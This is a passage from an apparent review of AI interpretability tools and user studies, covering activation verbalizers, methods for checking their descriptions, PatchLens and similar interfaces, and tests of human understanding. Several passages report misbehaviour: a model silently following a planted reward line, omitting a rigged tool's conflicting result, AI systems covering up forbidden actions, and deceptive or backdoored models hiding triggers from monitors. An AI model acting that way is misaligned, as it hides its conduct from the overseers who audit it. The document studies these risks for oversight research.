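Claims about broad themes are more often true than claims about specifics, and true claims are more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. These rules of thumb are useful, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues established them only for claims about the input text, which a judge could verify. Repetition is also weaker evidence than it seems, because neighbouring activations are similar and the same verbalizer describes them all. If it tends to add unsupported mentions of suspicion when describing blackmail scenarios, it will probably do so at every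 token.

### Checking a description

A reader should treat a description as a hypothesis, and most of the work lies in finding a test that it could fail. The cheapest tests come first:

1. **Pick a claim and check its details.** Choose one that recurs across tokens or repeated samples, and discard anything that the original text contradicts.
2. **Use a second method.** It should not be another language model writing prose, which could make the same plausible guess.
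3. **Change the prompt.** Remove or alter the supposed cause, keep the rest the same, and predict beforehand what will happen to both the description and the answer.
4. **Steer the model.** Change the activation as the claim suggests and compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size.

The audit of Opus 4.6 includes an example of the second step. The researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance, and also mentioned deception. An attribution graph confirmed the advance calculation, showing that features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem. The references to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the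 model had registered the discrepancy, but not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

For the third step, they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. Measured evaluation awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though some differences were too small to be meaningful. This fits the claim that the model represents the originals as tests, but a verbalizer that relied only on the prompt's wording would show the same drop, because the wording had changed. Changing the prompt is more informative when the model's behaviour also changes.

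Steering can separate these explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. At the end of that line of code, the descriptions mentioned that even numbers were rewarded. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at that token:

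$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}, \qquad \Delta = \hat h_{\text{edited}} - \hat h_{\text{original}}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Odd answers became much more common than after a random change. An earlier edit of the same kind, which replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description of the couplet, succeeded about half the time. That result is weaker evidence, because a vector built from text that repeatedly mentions mice might make the word "mouse" more likely in any context. The edit about rewards contained no odd numbers, so the model had to use the changed information to arrive at one.

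If the checks disagree, the reader should keep only the part of the claim that passed every check. If no check is possible, the interface should label the description as a guess, no matter how often it recurs.

### Models as teachers, and experts who ask

All these methods produce a text and leave the reader to work with it. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose a conversation in which the model teaches people about itself. The model would track what the user knows, offer explanations without waiting for a question, and adjust them over several turns. They imagine a chess tutor, which the grandmasters in the AlphaZero study did not have. It would recognize that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, then design puzzles around a concept just beyond the player's reach.

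Kim and colleagues propose the method without testing it in experiments, and discuss several objections. The most serious is that the method depends on a cooperative model. For models that might be deceptive, they recommend inspecting the internals directly. They also suggest a combined version, in which researchers alter a model's internals while it explains what is changing, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanation consistent with what the researchers could see.

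A cooperative model may still be wrong about itself. Kim and colleagues accept that models often don't know why they behave as they do, just as fluent speakers can't always state the rules of their grammar. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the explanation depends on the path the conversation takes, which makes it hard to reproduce or to compare with others. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a report at the end, so that other people can examine and criticise it. The report preserves the conclusions, but a second user who asked different questions might get a different report.

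*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) sets out a research agenda for a system that would let experts in fields other than AI question and correct models. A doctor could ask why a model recommends one drug over another, get an answer in medical terms and request a correction. The system would turn the question into hypotheses about the model's internals, test them, locate the components responsible and predict the side effects of changing them. Barez contrasts this with tools that learn to map activations to language. If the system worked, experts would receive claims that had already passed some of the checks above. The agenda divides the task into eight research questions and proposes experiments, so whether such a system can be built remains open.

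### Trusting a summary instead of understanding

One objection to this approach is that people who wanted to understand one AI system end up reading what another wrote about it. If they can't follow the evidence, they are just trusting the second system instead of the first.

Defenders can reply that people rely on instruments they couldn't build, and that a reader can spot-check a summary. This is a good reply when errors are common and checks are quick. If 5% of the claims are false, checking 20 at random gives a 64% chance of finding at least one error. If only 1% are false, the reader must check about 300 claims for a 95% chance. Looking up a quotation takes seconds, so checking 300 is feasible. Testing 300 claims about a model's reasoning with attribution graphs, at one to two hours each, would take 300 to 600 hours.

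Spot checks also miss omissions, because someone who samples claims from a summary never sees what it left out. To find omissions, the reader has to choose positions in the model's activity at random, examine them with another method and check whether the results appear in the summary. Even this may fail if some information can't be put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that models with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger, even though other methods can detect it.

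The verbalizer also starts as a copy of the model it describes, so an auditor might worry that a deceptive model would produce deceptive descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest the descriptions may be honest anyway, because the verbalizer's training rewards capturing as much of the activation as possible. This would need to be tested on models that try to hide something.

If understanding a model means being able to predict what it will do, even a summary that passes every check may not provide it. A summary saying that Opus 4.6 took a user for a Russian speaker describes only one conversation, while a reader who learns about the mismatched training data can predict which other prompts will cause the problem. Kim and colleagues propose using prediction tests to check for this kind of understanding. Descriptions might not help, since tools for reading activations gave AI agents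 no advantage on such a test.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has nevertheless moved towards tools of this kind. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that the team used to aim mainly for a full mechanistic understanding of neural networks, but now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

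One of Lindsey's reasons is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while translating activations into text is turning out to be feasible. Another is that written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what models are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents need to know what the model was representing when it acted and have to explain their findings to the public.

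Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard, and the errors in the published descriptions support that judgement. A monitor can still be useful when some of its descriptions are wrong, if it directs investigators to transcripts they would otherwise have missed. But to clear a model because the descriptions contain nothing alarming, investigators would need to be confident that the descriptions omit nothing important, and no test so far justifies that confidence.

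## Building an interface for people without technical training

A specialist needs an hour or two to read an attribution graph, and most people cannot check a plain-English description of an activation. PatchLens, published by Lincroft and colleagues in 2026, lets people with no technical training run an interpretability experiment themselves. A trial published with it had mixed results.

### A workshop with philosophy students

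The project began with a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students, none of whom had done machine learning research. They worked through a programming notebook that applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B, then explored a question of their own. Ten students finished, and nine of them found something potentially interesting. One student wanted to know whether gender stereotypes appear in the middle layers and tried the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student did not know how to draw a general conclusion about the model from this result.

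From the workshop and earlier research, Lincroft and colleagues identified five design challenges:

1. Internal states have no readable form. The notebook displayed them as heatmaps, but ten of the 13 students had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, and many couldn't relate them to the model's layers.
2. An intervention is only one part of an experiment. The user also needs a suitable prompt, preferably with a one-token answer, and has to work out what the result means.
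3. An informative result can look like a fault. A researcher can learn from a patch that doesn't change the output, while a beginner may think the tool is broken.
4. Results don't come with their limits attached. Nothing in the output of a successful patch tells the user how little a single patch proves.
5. The model isn't the one people know. The students were confused that it predicted a token at every position, and several doubted that a model without an assistant's training could help with their questions.

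### Words that people can drag

PatchLens displays a prompt as a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Each cell shows the token the logit lens ranks first, with darker shading for higher probabilities. Clicking a cell lists its ten highest-ranked tokens and highlights the earlier positions and layers that could have contributed to it.

To patch an activation, the user drags a cell from one prompt's grid to the same layer in another prompt's grid. A third grid then shows the patched run and uses colour to mark the inserted activation and the cells that changed. In the Colosseum example, dragging the "Tower" cell changes "Rome" to "Paris". Users can therefore intervene on the words they have just read without writing code or handling vectors.

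The grid fits only 8 to 12 layers on the screen, and the largest model available has 126, so users have to skip or fold away most of them. The researchers also chose the ordinary logit lens over more accurate versions, which need fitting to each model and would add another step to explain. As a result, beginners will see some words from early layers that mean very little.

A guided activity of nine units introduces the two techniques. Each unit sets a task, explains a concept, loads prompts that the researchers have tested, and suggests that users write one of their own. Hints appear only on request. The first hints show users where to look, and the last loads a working experiment. Opening screens explain how the model differs from assistants such as ChatGPT.

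Much of this guidance came from a pilot with ten more philosophy students. Nine of them filled in a standard usability questionnaire and gave the first version an average of 51.9 out of 100, well below the usual benchmark of 68. The students couldn't navigate the tool without outside help, so the researchers moved the instructions into it. Two students lost confidence in the tool after prompts ending in a space gave misleading results, a bug the researchers fixed. Two others found the screen crowded, but the researchers kept the dense grid because it shows how a prediction develops across layers. Participants in the main trial complained about the layout again.

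### The trial against Transformer Explainer

The researchers compared PatchLens with the most widely used interactive tool for learning about transformers. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a website that shows text flowing through GPT-2 as coloured bands. Users can change the prompt and the settings that control how randomly the model picks its next token. More than 563,000 people have used it, according to Georgia Tech's *Transformer Explainer Shows How AI is More Math than Human*. The website teaches the transformer architecture, while PatchLens shows how one prediction forms.

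The trial had 61 participants, recruited online, with no formal background in AI. Chance decided which tool each person used. After the session, they answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how chatbots produce text. One asked what it means when a model writes that it is "99% sure" of something false. (The figure is generated text, like the rest of the sentence.)

| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
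|---|---|---|
| Questions correct, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Mentioned trouble operating the interface | 34% | 10% |
| Mentioned jargon or missing background | 9% | 45% |

The largest difference was in the prompts. PatchLens users wrote 78 from scratch, often by putting their own content into a question from the tutorial. One tutorial prompt, "Earlier I told you my favorite color. My favorite color is", shows that the model has access only to what is in the prompt. A participant followed it with "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday". Because both tools accept any text, Lincroft and colleagues conclude that people explore more when a tool has shown them what to ask. That is plausible, but PatchLens displays nothing until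 the user runs a prompt, and every unit suggests writing one. Transformer Explainer opens with a finished example, and nine of its 29 users never ran a prompt. Writing more prompts was also not associated with a higher score.

Of the four experience ratings, only mental demand differed clearly between the groups. Both groups rated it high, and the gap came mostly from ten PatchLens users who rated it below 7, compared with two in the other group. PatchLens also teaches far fewer technical terms, so its users may have found it easier partly because it covers less.

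The researchers say that PatchLens users struggled with the interface and Transformer Explainer users with the material. The users' comments only partly support this, because 38% of PatchLens users had trouble understanding what the rows, layers or cells meant, compared with 24% of Transformer Explainer users, and knowing what a layer is seems to be part of the material. The comments were also short and hard to classify, and the two researchers who coded them often disagreed before resolving their differences.

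### What the inconclusive score allows

PatchLens users scored 1.22 questions lower on average than Transformer Explainer users, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.78 lower to 0.34 higher. The interval includes zero, so the trial doesn't establish that Transformer Explainer taught more. It doesn't show that the tools taught equally well either, because the results are compatible with a lead of nearly three questions for Transformer Explainer. To claim equivalence, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand how small a difference is negligible. With a limit of one question, for example, the whole interval would have to lie between −1 and 1.

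The result does make it unlikely that PatchLens's hands-on experiments have a large advantage over a tour of the architecture on this test. At this level of confidence, it excludes a lead of more than about a third of a question.

The trial could reliably detect only differences of 2.20 questions or more. The number of people needed grows with the square of the precision, so detecting a difference of 1.22 would take roughly

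$$61 \times \left(\frac{2.20}{1.22}\right)^2 \approx 198$$

participants. The gap also depends on some debatable choices. One question used the word "weights", which Transformer Explainer teaches and the PatchLens tutorial doesn't. Without that question, the gap shrinks to 0.91 out of 12. Putting back six people whom the researchers had excluded, mostly for changing their answers to get past the screening, shrinks it to 0.54 out of 13. Transformer Explainer stays ahead in every version.

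A more basic problem is that the participants took no test beforehand and there was no group without a tool, so nobody knows how much either tool taught them. The questions covered only material that both tools could teach, which was fair to Transformer Explainer but left out what is special about PatchLens. Someone could have learned what moving the "Tower" activation proves and earned no points for it, so it is still unknown whether beginners can interpret a patch correctly.

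### Why confidence didn't follow the scores

PatchLens users rated their understanding slightly higher than the other group did but answered fewer questions correctly (57% versus 67%). Both differences could be due to chance, so this is weak evidence that PatchLens makes people overconfident. There is clearer evidence that people barely distinguished between topics when rating themselves, as 15 of the 61 gave the same rating to all nine learning objectives. Because the ratings varied so little, a gap between self-ratings and test scores appears wherever the scores are low.

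In both groups, people who rated themselves higher overall tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52. The ratings therefore gave a rough idea of who had understood more, but they were a poor guide to which topics people had understood or which tool had taught them better.

When people rate their own understanding, they may be judging how easily they followed the material instead of whether they could use it. Cho and colleagues gave 90 beginners either Transformer Explainer, a blog post or a video. Transformer Explainer users answered 73.3% of seven quiz questions correctly, significantly more than either of the other groups. The video group scored about as badly as the blog group but rated its understanding about as highly as the Transformer Explainer group did. One viewer gave a rating of 4 out of 5, then admitted forgetting the details by the time of the quiz. *Irresponsible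 Counselors* (2026) describes a similar result by Chromik and colleagues, whose participants felt they understood an AI system after reading its explanations but predicted its decisions poorly in new cases.

Interactive tools may add to the problem. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) argues that people mistake a feeling of understanding for an ability to intervene. A PatchLens user who has just turned "Rome" into "Paris" really has intervened, so they may assume that the same cell would work for other landmarks.

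### Putting an explanation under the diagram

Another way to help beginners with a difficult diagram is to explain it in a paragraph underneath. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web tool that does this for three views of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The first view is a heatmap of how strongly each token in the prompt influenced each token in the answer. The second is a three-dimensional plot that compares the prompt with "function vectors", each the average activation for one kind of task, such as naming capitals. The third is a circuit graph built from transcoder features. A second model, which can read images, writes each explanation from the picture and a summary of the data.

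ELIA then splits many of these explanations into separate claims and checks them. Between 87% and 100% of the claims passed, depending on the type of explanation. For claims about numbers, a program compares the text with the data, which is a good safeguard against misread charts. For vaguer claims, the same model that wrote the explanation judges whether the claim is plausible. In one example, it approved a statement that early layers encode the basic elements of the text because this is a "well-established general principle". That statement would pass on almost any prompt, so the reader learns nothing from it about this one. Because the checks compare the text with the analysis behind the diagram, they also can't catch an analysis that misrepresents the model.

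Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA on 18 computer science undergraduates, most of whom had limited experience with language models. The students used all three views and answered three multiple-choice questions on each. Novices got 95% right, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. The researchers take this small gap as a sign that the explanations helped novices catch up. But every student saw the explanations, so the students might have done just as well with the diagrams alone, and scores so close to the maximum leave little room for a gap. The students also relied on the person running the session for context, which someone using ELIA alone couldn't do.

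Their reactions to the diagrams are more useful to a designer. The heatmap got the lowest median rating in the study, 3 out of 5 for ease of use, and the main circuit graph showed too much at once. The three-dimensional plot got a median of 5 out of 5 for clarity. However, like a two-dimensional feature map, it can put unrelated tasks next to each other, and a student who finds the plot clear may not notice this.

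### Showing a few traits in everyday words

People who want to use a model rather than study it may need only a handful of measures. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) put four measures next to a chat window, showing how the model represented the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users could change these and get a new answer. In one of the researchers' own tests, the chatbot first suggested direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. A control like this lets people see whether a measure affects the answers. The 19 people who tried the dashboard mostly had science or technology backgrounds, so their reactions may not be typical.

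Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, built a similar display for people designing their own chatbot. The designer writes a system prompt, which tells the model how to behave before the conversation starts. A circular chart then displays predicted levels of traits such as empathy, sycophancy and toxicity. To measure empathy, the researchers had a small Llama model answer questions under instructions to be either compassionate or detached. Subtracting the average activation of the detached answers from that of the compassionate ones gives a direction, $b$. If $a$ is the activation at the last token of a new system prompt, its empathy score is

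$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert}$$

which is how far $a$ extends in that direction. The tool then rescales the scores so that users can compare traits.

Some of the scores are much more trustworthy than others. The researchers tested them on system prompts written to express each trait at five levels. The intended level explained 73–90% of the variation in the score for five of the eight traits, including empathy and toxicity, but only 34% for hallucination. The chart draws all the scores the same way, so a designer couldn't tell from it that the hallucination score is less reliable.

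Eighty people recruited online each designed a chatbot for emotional support and talked to it for up to ten minutes. Those who saw the chart reported more trust in their chatbot afterwards than those who didn't (5.60 vs. 5.13 out of 7). But they were no more confident about predicting unintended behaviour, revised their prompts about as often, and ended up with similar chatbots. They still rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and were keen to use it again.

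The chart may not have caused the extra trust. The group that saw it had reported slightly more trust beforehand, and the change in trust didn't differ significantly between the groups. The difference in final trust (p = 0.042) was also the only significant result among ten comparisons of the questionnaire answers, so it could easily be due to chance. Even if the effect is real, more trust helps only if the chatbot is trustworthy, and the study didn't measure whether it was.

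Karny and colleagues also report that participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits when predicting what their system prompts would produce, and argue that people therefore need such tools. But the researchers compared these predictions with the internal scores, not with what the chatbots said. A participant who expected a funny chatbot and got one would still count as wrong if the funniness score was low. Participants made their predictions before seeing the chart and didn't repeat them afterwards, so the study can't show whether the chart helped. One participant's comment suggests that it sometimes could. The participant had asked for honesty, saw on the chart that honesty wasn't a priority, and then got false information from the chatbot.

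### Choosing what a beginner sees and does

Guided first experiments have the most evidence behind them, though it is mainly users' opinions. In an early test of Transformer Explainer with 145 people, 74% preferred it to a blog post, but some didn't know what to look at first. Cho and colleagues added a 20-step guide that highlights the relevant part of the screen, and these complaints almost disappeared. In a later trial, users rated the guide as the most useful feature. Nobody has compared the same tool with and without its guide, so it is unclear how much the guide helps people learn.

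*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, found mixed evidence for interactivity itself. In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) gave each of 605 people either an interactive tutorial on one of four AI topics, a PDF of the same material, or nothing. After accounting for earlier scores, they found no significant difference between the three groups. On the language-model topic, scores fell in all three. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to learn about and need more guidance, while Lincroft and colleagues suspect that the tutorial represented the model badly. Neither explanation accounts for the fall among people who had no tutorial. The second test used additional questions, which may have been harder.

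Putting caveats next to results makes sense, since people are unlikely to remember a warning from an earlier screen. But no study here tested where to put them, and Lincroft and colleagues say that PatchLens only partly does this. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* warns that users may dismiss caveats when a result agrees with their intuition. Turning the caveat into a prediction task might work better, because getting a prediction wrong would teach users the limit more memorably than reading about it. After a successful patch, the tool could load a second pair of landmarks and ask the user to predict whether the same cell will change the answer.

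Readable units appeal to people. Almost half of the PatchLens users said they liked seeing what the model was doing, compared with a quarter of the Transformer Explainer users. However, more than a third of the PatchLens users had trouble with the grid, so readable cells aren't enough. The interface could start with a single row and a few layers, then add the rest once the user can say what a cell means. Users will take everyday words such as "honest" on a trait chart in their usual sense, which is also the risk with the name "sentiment neuron".

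Users also value entering their own text, which was among the highest-rated features of Transformer Explainer. But in PatchLens, many natural prompts give poor results. A prompt that stops at the end of a sentence may produce only a full stop, and an answer that takes several tokens appears as a fragment. The tool could detect these cases before running the experiment and suggest a rewording. Otherwise, beginners may blame the model or themselves for results caused by a badly chosen prompt.

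## Testing whether people understand what they are shown

Someone can like an interface, find it easy to use and still be unable to predict what the model will do. To test this, a researcher has to ask them something about the model that the interface hasn't already shown them. Before the test, the researcher needs to state the claim, choose a task that could prove it wrong, decide what to compare the interface with, and set the number of participants.

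### Stating the claim

The claim "Our feature pages make the model understandable" is too vague to test. A testable version is that people who read a feature's label are better at predicting whether the feature will be active on a new text than people who see only the example texts. This version specifies a task and a comparison, and it could turn out to be false.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that an evaluation should match the contribution that researchers claim. They distinguish three levels:

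| Level | What happens | Example for a feature browser |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The intended users do their real work | Auditors look for a fault in a model |
| Human-grounded | People do a simplified version of the work | Volunteers predict whether a feature is active on a new text |
| Functionally grounded | A program computes a substitute measure | A language model makes the same predictions from the label |

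Functionally grounded tests are the easiest to run, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the substitute. Most scores for feature labels are functionally grounded. For instance, *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, has GPT-4o mini read a label and predict which of 14 texts activate the feature. It cites an earlier finding that such judgements correlate with people's. This correlation supports using the score to rank labels, but it doesn't show that people can use a high-scoring label for anything. Similarly, volunteers who can predict when a feature is active may be no better at finding real faults.

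### Choosing the task

In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues recommend four tasks for testing explanations on people:

| Task | What people do | What the researcher measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Predict the model's behaviour on new inputs | Accuracy with and without the explanation |
| Identification | Find the cause of an error in the model's output | Accuracy and time, with and without the explanation |
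| Intervention | Propose a fix for an error | Share of fixes that work |
| Agreement | Explain the same evidence independently, for example by labelling a feature from its example texts | Agreement with one another and with machine-written explanations |

On the prediction task, Barez and colleagues call the uplift explanation utility:

$$U = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

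If people predict correctly 75% of the time with an explanation and 60% without it, the utility is 0.15. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest a harder variant, in which people see an input and the model's output, then have to say what change to the input would produce a different output.

The researcher also has to decide what people should predict. Most experiments ask about one component, such as whether a feature is active on a new text. Someone could do well on this without knowing what the model will write. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) notes that interpretability researchers rarely try to predict a model's outputs on unseen inputs. It also reports that patterns inside some models predicted which rule the models would follow on unfamiliar inputs, even though removing the patterns didn't change the behaviour. People could therefore pass a prediction test using an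 explanation that doesn't reflect how the model produces its behaviour, so the researcher also has to intervene on the model.

For the agreement task, the raw percentage can be misleading. Suppose two people each judge a feature to be active in 10 of 100 texts, and they give the same answer on 86. That sounds high, but they would agree on 82 by chance, because both usually answer "inactive". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

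$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.86 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.22$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. People can still agree on a wrong interpretation.

### Early tests on image networks

Researchers tested people's understanding of image networks before sparse autoencoders had produced millions of language model features. A popular way to explain a unit in an image network was then feature visualisation, which generates a synthetic image that activates the unit as strongly as possible. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether these images help people predict what a unit responds to.

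Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly, so guessing would be right half the time. In the first experiment, ten people did this with synthetic reference images, with natural photographs, and with no reference images. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, 92% with photographs, and close to 50% without reference images. Their correct answers were also 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs.

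The researchers had included the photographs only as a simple baseline. But these photographs, which came from an existing collection, helped people more than the synthetic images did. Without this comparison, the synthetic images would have looked like a clear success, with an explanation utility of about 0.32.

A second experiment with 23 people confirmed the advantage of photographs, with scores of 91% to 72% with the same display. When people saw only one strongly activating image, the scores fell to 73% and about 65%. People who knew this kind of network did no better than those who didn't, so tests like this may not need experts. Borowski and colleagues also found only a small, non-significant difference between units that other researchers had picked as especially interpretable and randomly chosen ones.

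*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the same task to compare nine networks. They ranged in size from GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to a network with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 online participants gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units.

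With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and some seemed harder. Networks that classified images more accurately, or made more human-like decisions, were no more interpretable. This contradicts the hope that larger models would become interpretable on their own, at least for single units of these image networks.

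All these scores come from an easy version of the task, in which one photograph was among those that activated the unit about most strongly in the collection and the other among those that activated it about most weakly. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme photographs, taking the strong one from the 99th percentile of activity. Accuracy fell sharply with natural references and almost to chance with synthetic ones. Units that were easy to interpret in the first version were not necessarily easy to interpret in the harder one.

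The researchers found no sign of separate peaks in the distribution of activity. Such peaks could have meant that a unit responds to one kind of image at its highest activity and another just below, which would make the harder questions unfair. The study's result suggests that people had learned to recognise the images that activate a unit most without learning much about the rest of its behaviour. A test should therefore include questions from the whole range of activity.

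### Repeating the test on language model features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the idea to text. Each question has five short texts, four that activate a feature and one "intruder" that doesn't. Highlighting marks the active tokens, plus some random tokens in the intruder. The person has to pick out the intruder, and someone guessing at random would be right 20% of the time. The test uses no label, so it measures whether a feature follows a pattern people can recognise, even if nobody can describe it.

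Paulo and Belrose answered the questions themselves for 56 features of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They were right 65% of the time overall and 78% when the texts came from the top tenth of the activity range. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Since they work on sparse autoencoders, other people might do worse. Readers might also spot some intruders because the random highlighting looks arbitrary, without working out what the feature responds to.

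They then gave the same task to language models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the features much as the people did, with a correlation of 0.85. The two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other on a smaller set of 40 features. People usually scored somewhat higher than the model, so the automatic score probably doesn't depend on patterns that people can't see. Measuring how similar the texts' embeddings are takes less compute, but the resulting scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with people's.

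A language model can therefore replace people when the aim is to rank features on this task. Human answers are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, testing the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would cost about $120 million. Researchers who test only a sample have to say what they sampled from. *ScopeSAE* (2026), for example, scores 100 features per method, chosen randomly from those that pass filters for activity and number of contexts, so its average doesn't describe the features that were filtered out.

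With few questions per feature, some features will also pass by luck. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the intruder test to a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. It counts a feature as interpretable only if at least half the answers are right. Even with 24 questions, the fewest for any feature, guessing would get half of them right at most once in a thousand attempts. Under a looser rule, which required only that the answers beat guessing at the 5% significance level, 61 of 141 features would have passed. If none of the 141 had been interpretable, about seven would still have passed.

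### Choosing the comparison

Test questions can reveal the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* examines a common automatic test in which a language model reads a label and a text with some tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. In tests stored on Neuronpedia for GPT-2 features, texts that activated the feature had 1.9 marks on average, while the others had 3.6. A simple rule that counted marks, and used the number of marks in inactive texts, reached a balanced accuracy of 97%, compared with 84% for the language models that read the labels. A similar rule that did not use the number of marks in inactive texts still scored 90% on new features.

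A score of 84% is poor evidence for a label if a rule that doesn't use the label can score higher. People who answer the same questions could also pick up on the marks, perhaps without realising it. The study didn't show that the language models were counting marks or that published rankings of features are wrong.

On ordinary passages without these cues, one model did rely on the labels. Its predictions of activity correlated with the real values at 0.33 with the right labels and 0.01 with shuffled ones.

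A human test can use several comparison groups, each of which answers a different question:

| What the comparison group sees | What it tells the researcher |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the feature | How much people can guess from the questions alone |
| Example texts without a label | Whether the label adds anything to the examples |
| A label from another feature | Whether the right label matters, or any plausible label would do |
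| An explanation written by a person | How close the tool comes to a good human explanation |

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider human-written explanations an important baseline for work on real tasks. For most feature tools, though, I think the most important comparison group is the one that sees only examples, because plain photographs did so well.

### When a clear display makes people worse

Professionals can misread the tools meant for them. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) studied how data scientists use two popular tools, by observing 11 of them at work and surveying 197. One tool builds models that add up a separate curve for each input, and the other, SHAP, divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. According to Hong, Hullman and Bertini's *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), the study found that data scientists often misused the tools and trusted the results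 too much.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) isolated the effect of how a model is displayed. In the first of its four experiments, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Four groups had help from a simple model, and a fifth had none. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and people either saw how it weighted them or didn't. All four versions gave the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour between these four groups had to come from the presentation.

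For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the weights were less likely to correct these mistakes than people who couldn't. A prediction test using only ordinary apartments would have favoured showing the weights, even though this made people worse at noticing errors. A test for auditors needs cases where the model is wrong as well as typical ones.

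The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, they added a message pointing out unusual apartments, and the difference between the displays nearly disappeared. People who saw the weights had also corrected mistakes better in the third experiment, where they estimated each price before seeing the model. Both changes would be easy to try in an interpretability tool, which could flag unusual inputs or ask for a prediction before showing its graph. These participants were laypeople working with a very simple model, so the effect may differ in size for specialists reading attribution graphs.

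In a newer experiment, explanations raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The volunteers then predicted its answers to follow-up questions, first without an explanation and then with one GPT-4 had written. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700.

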